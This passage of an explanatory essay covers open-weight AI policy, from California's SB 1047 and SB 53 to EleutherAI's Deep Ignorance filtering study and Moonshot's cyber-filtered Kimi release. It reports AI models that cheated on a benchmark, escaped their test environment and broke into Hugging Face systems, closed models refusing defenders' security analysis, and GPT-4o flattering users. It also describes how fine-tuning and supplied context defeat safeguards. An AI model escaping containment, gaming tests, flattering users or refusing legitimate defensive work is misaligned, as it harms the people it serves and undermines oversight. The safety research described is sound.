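Little of the credit for these changes belongs to the letter, because Anthropic and others had asked for several of the same ones, and Wiener named Anthropic when he announced them. The $10 million rule helped start-ups that adapt open models, but it didn't help a company like Meta that publishes them, which would still have had to take reasonable care over what others did with its weights.

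The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had publicly expressed concern about a chilling effect on open source, but his veto message gave other reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

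His second reason resembles the letter's request that duties should depend partly on the effect on end users. His first reason was that the threshold would miss dangerous small models, whereas the letter's signatories feared it would come to cover small developers. That July, NTIA had given his view some support, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. A law based on that reasoning could cover models of the size that EleutherAI trains, which SB 1047 never would have.

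### SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

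Under SB 53, a large company that publishes its weights has the same reporting duties as one that keeps them private. But the law drops the parts of SB 1047 that made publishing legally risky. It has no shutdown requirement and no general duty of care over what others do with modified copies. Large developers have to explain how they protect their weights from theft, but this rule covers only *unreleased* weights, so they are still free to publish them. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it takes on duties only if they use more than $10^{26}$ calculations themselves. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, the part of SB 1047 that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had liked.

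## Misuse, irreversible release and safeguards built into open models

SB 53 left large developers free to publish their weights. Critics of open release worry about the small minority of users who mean harm. These users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, and the developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw their copies.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

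Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Researchers have also found open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. But closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models will add.

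In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders.

Amodei said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. He thought such a ban would do nothing about misuse, since the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

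### Counting the expected deaths

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post, considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author estimates that publishing such models, rather than keeping them behind good safeguards, would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average, since most years would probably pass without a pandemic caused by these weapons, but in a rare year one would kill millions of people.

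The author starts from Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people, and guesses that open release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives

$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$$

expected deaths a year. Getting to 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.3%, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than Covid. The author does think that extreme outcomes make up much of the risk, and calls the estimate quite uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, more than the author expects the ordinary economic benefits of open weights to be worth.

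Even so, the author would not campaign against publishing such models. The author is more worried that AI systems will take over from humans, and puts the chance of that at roughly 30%. Open weights could reduce that chance by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Biderman described the first of these benefits to the senators, but this author also estimates the harm from publishing.

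By the author's estimates, even a small benefit would be enough. The post puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. The 100,000 deaths expected in a year are a little over 0.001% of the roughly eight billion people alive, so a release would offset them by lowering that 20% by about a thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure it goes in the right direction. The author admits that open models may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which would probably be bad.

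A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with small ones. The author agreed that there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter, and added that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, as Anthropic has since done for METR.

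The author expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. The first condition no longer looks remote. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months.

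The author wants developers to remove dangerous virology from the training text whether or not they release the model. That might cut the risk by only a factor of two or three, because would-be terrorists could still fine-tune the model on the missing material.

### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI tested this idea in August 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and researchers from Oxford. They used pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Biderman had the original idea for the project. Belrose was not an author, though the team thanked her for helpful discussions.

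In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 91% of the documents with very little computing. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checked the rest for dangerous content. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

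The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the same design as one of the Pythia models. One was trained on the unfiltered text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. For a weaker version, they used the classifier in the final phase to keep more harmless science.

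The team also applied circuit breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a dangerous subject comes up. The team could then compare a model that had never learned about a dangerous subject with one that had learned about it but could no longer use that knowledge.

To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed those that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second, harder version, the team didn't show the model the options and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

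The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge further. Filtering had no visible effect on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

The differences were much larger when the researchers tried to break the safeguards.

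| Attempt to recover the knowledge | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No recovery | Rapid recovery |
| Fine-tuning on weapons-related biology | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Resistance for less than a tenth as long |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Model used it | Model largely failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the answer | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

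The first row matters for ordinary users because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can accidentally destroy circuit breaking, but it would not restore the biology knowledge missing from a filtered model.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms. Their own attempts took less than a day on two chips, and someone able to do a hundred steps can almost certainly do thousands. They had more hope that attackers would struggle to find good training material. The documents they used came from a project that had cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, but they didn't know how much of it an attacker would need.

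The third row of the table shows a bigger limitation. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. This is only partly reassuring, because an amateur might find the paper and still need help to understand it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, but no combination of defenses resisted both fine-tuning and a supplied answer.

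The models were also small and had limited knowledge even without filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original multiple-choice test, not far above the score it could have got by picking the longest answers. The result is encouraging because it shows that filtering can keep a weak model from learning the removed material, but a frontier model might infer more from the data that remains.

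### What EleutherAI conceded

In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, EleutherAI accepts that suppressing knowledge after training is only plausibly effective when people use a model through interfaces the developer monitors. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, wrote that such safeguards are "ineffective for open-weight models" because bad actors can easily remove them. The critics share this premise, but EleutherAI argues that a developer may still be able to publish a model safely if it never learned the most dangerous information.

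The result also bears on the joint letter about SB 1047, in which Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face argued that a developer can't vouch for modified copies of a model that don't exist yet. Filtering lets the developer say that anyone who wants the missing knowledge in those copies will have to supply it. It can't support a guarantee, but it makes a duty of reasonable care look less impossible to meet than it did in 2024.

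Developers of closed models can also filter their training text, and then let trusted biologists consult the missing material through a database that other customers can't reach. With an open model, anyone who has that material can give it to the model. Filtering may therefore work better for closed models than for the open ones EleutherAI advocates.

The project is still the best example of outsiders contributing to safety. Several large companies had mentioned filtering their training text by then, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. EleutherAI published its code and 18 models. *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* describes these as one unfiltered baseline and 17 models with filtering or other safeguards. But the team withheld its dataset of filtered pretraining text "in an abundance of caution", so even EleutherAI does not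 think everything should be public.

### Facts and skills

Filtering seems to work much better against some dangers than others. Two other teams had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at changing its propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to guess it. A model doesn't need any precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

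Hacking is harder to classify because it depends partly on knowing facts about particular attacks and partly on skill at reading and writing code, which many customers want from a model. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws.

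| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have improved on its predecessor by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining gain probably came from better programming in general. On a test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

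This was a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the filtering presumably applied only to the later training and didn't remove what K3 had already learned. A model trained from scratch without the material might do worse at hacking. But K3 solved only a third of the tasks, and further training without the attack material still raised that to 81%. This suggests filtering alone won't prevent a model that is good at programming from becoming good at hacking.

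Moonshot's aim of not pushing the limits is a version of the marginal risk standard, and by its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. However, this standard loosens whenever someone publishes a more capable model. If each developer stays just below the best open model, none of them adds much risk alone, but a single careless release lets all the others release more capable models too.

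### The letter of July 2026

Open models also have defensive uses. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, the leading closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company ran open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A closed developer could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, but it would have to know who they were.

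That month the Trump administration was debating how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Mozilla and Hugging Face signed, but EleutherAI was not among the original 25. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the list had grown to 235 by 2 August. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists EleutherAI, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. As with the letter on SB 1047, no individuals signed.

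Much of the letter is about competition and American leadership, but its safety argument is closer to EleutherAI's. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a broad community can find flaws and develop safeguards. They also ask for more computing power for researchers, as Biderman had. They acknowledge that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of a model, but they don't mention data filtering, which would have been a better answer than anything in the letter.

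Commercial interests explain some of the disagreement. Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed models, while Nvidia profits from any model that needs chips. EleutherAI has no closed product to protect, although CoreWeave, which donated computing power for the *Deep Ignorance* filters, also signed the letter.

Amodei replied three days after the letter appeared. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release. The letter's signatories preferred protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would mean that more of the evidence came after release.

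The blogger Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, thought that Anthropic was in effect advocating a ban on open weights. Whether that is fair depends on how models are tested. If testers try a model as the developer ships it, its refusals count in its favour and an open model can pass. If they also fine-tune it, as a real attacker could, the refusals count for very little, and a closed model might pass while an identical open one failed. This would not ban all open-weight models, because Amodei would exempt less capable ones, but it could well ban the most powerful. Filtering the training data would be one of the few ways for a powerful open model to pass.

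Amodei also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Without China, American developers would face the tests while companies like Moonshot could keep publishing models.

### Unsolved problems

There is still no good standard test of how well open models withstand attacks. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. For six of them, it described some effort to make the training data safer. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included results from fine-tuning the model to cause harm, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but outsiders can't evaluate unreported safeguards.

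Better testing would still miss many ways to attack a model, because a safeguard can withstand one kind of modification and fail against another, and trying them all would cost too much. Even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. It remains unclear whether finding suitable training material is a serious obstacle.

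The main uncertainty about filtering is how well it scales. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they may need stricter filters, and they may be able to piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. The filter also has to work in every language in the training text. A developer may not discover that it failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Filtering has reduced knowledge of dangerous biology in several studies, but one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, and Casper and colleagues say that differences in how developers apply it may matter a great deal.

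Researchers also struggle to track what happens to models after release. Developers can hide a watermark in a model's weights to make copies recognisable, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make the watermark undetectable. Releasing a model in stages, starting with monitored access, would let developers notice problems while they can still change their plans. The documentation for the ten model families never mentioned doing this for safety. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, since the work is expensive and enough fine-tuning can undo any of them.
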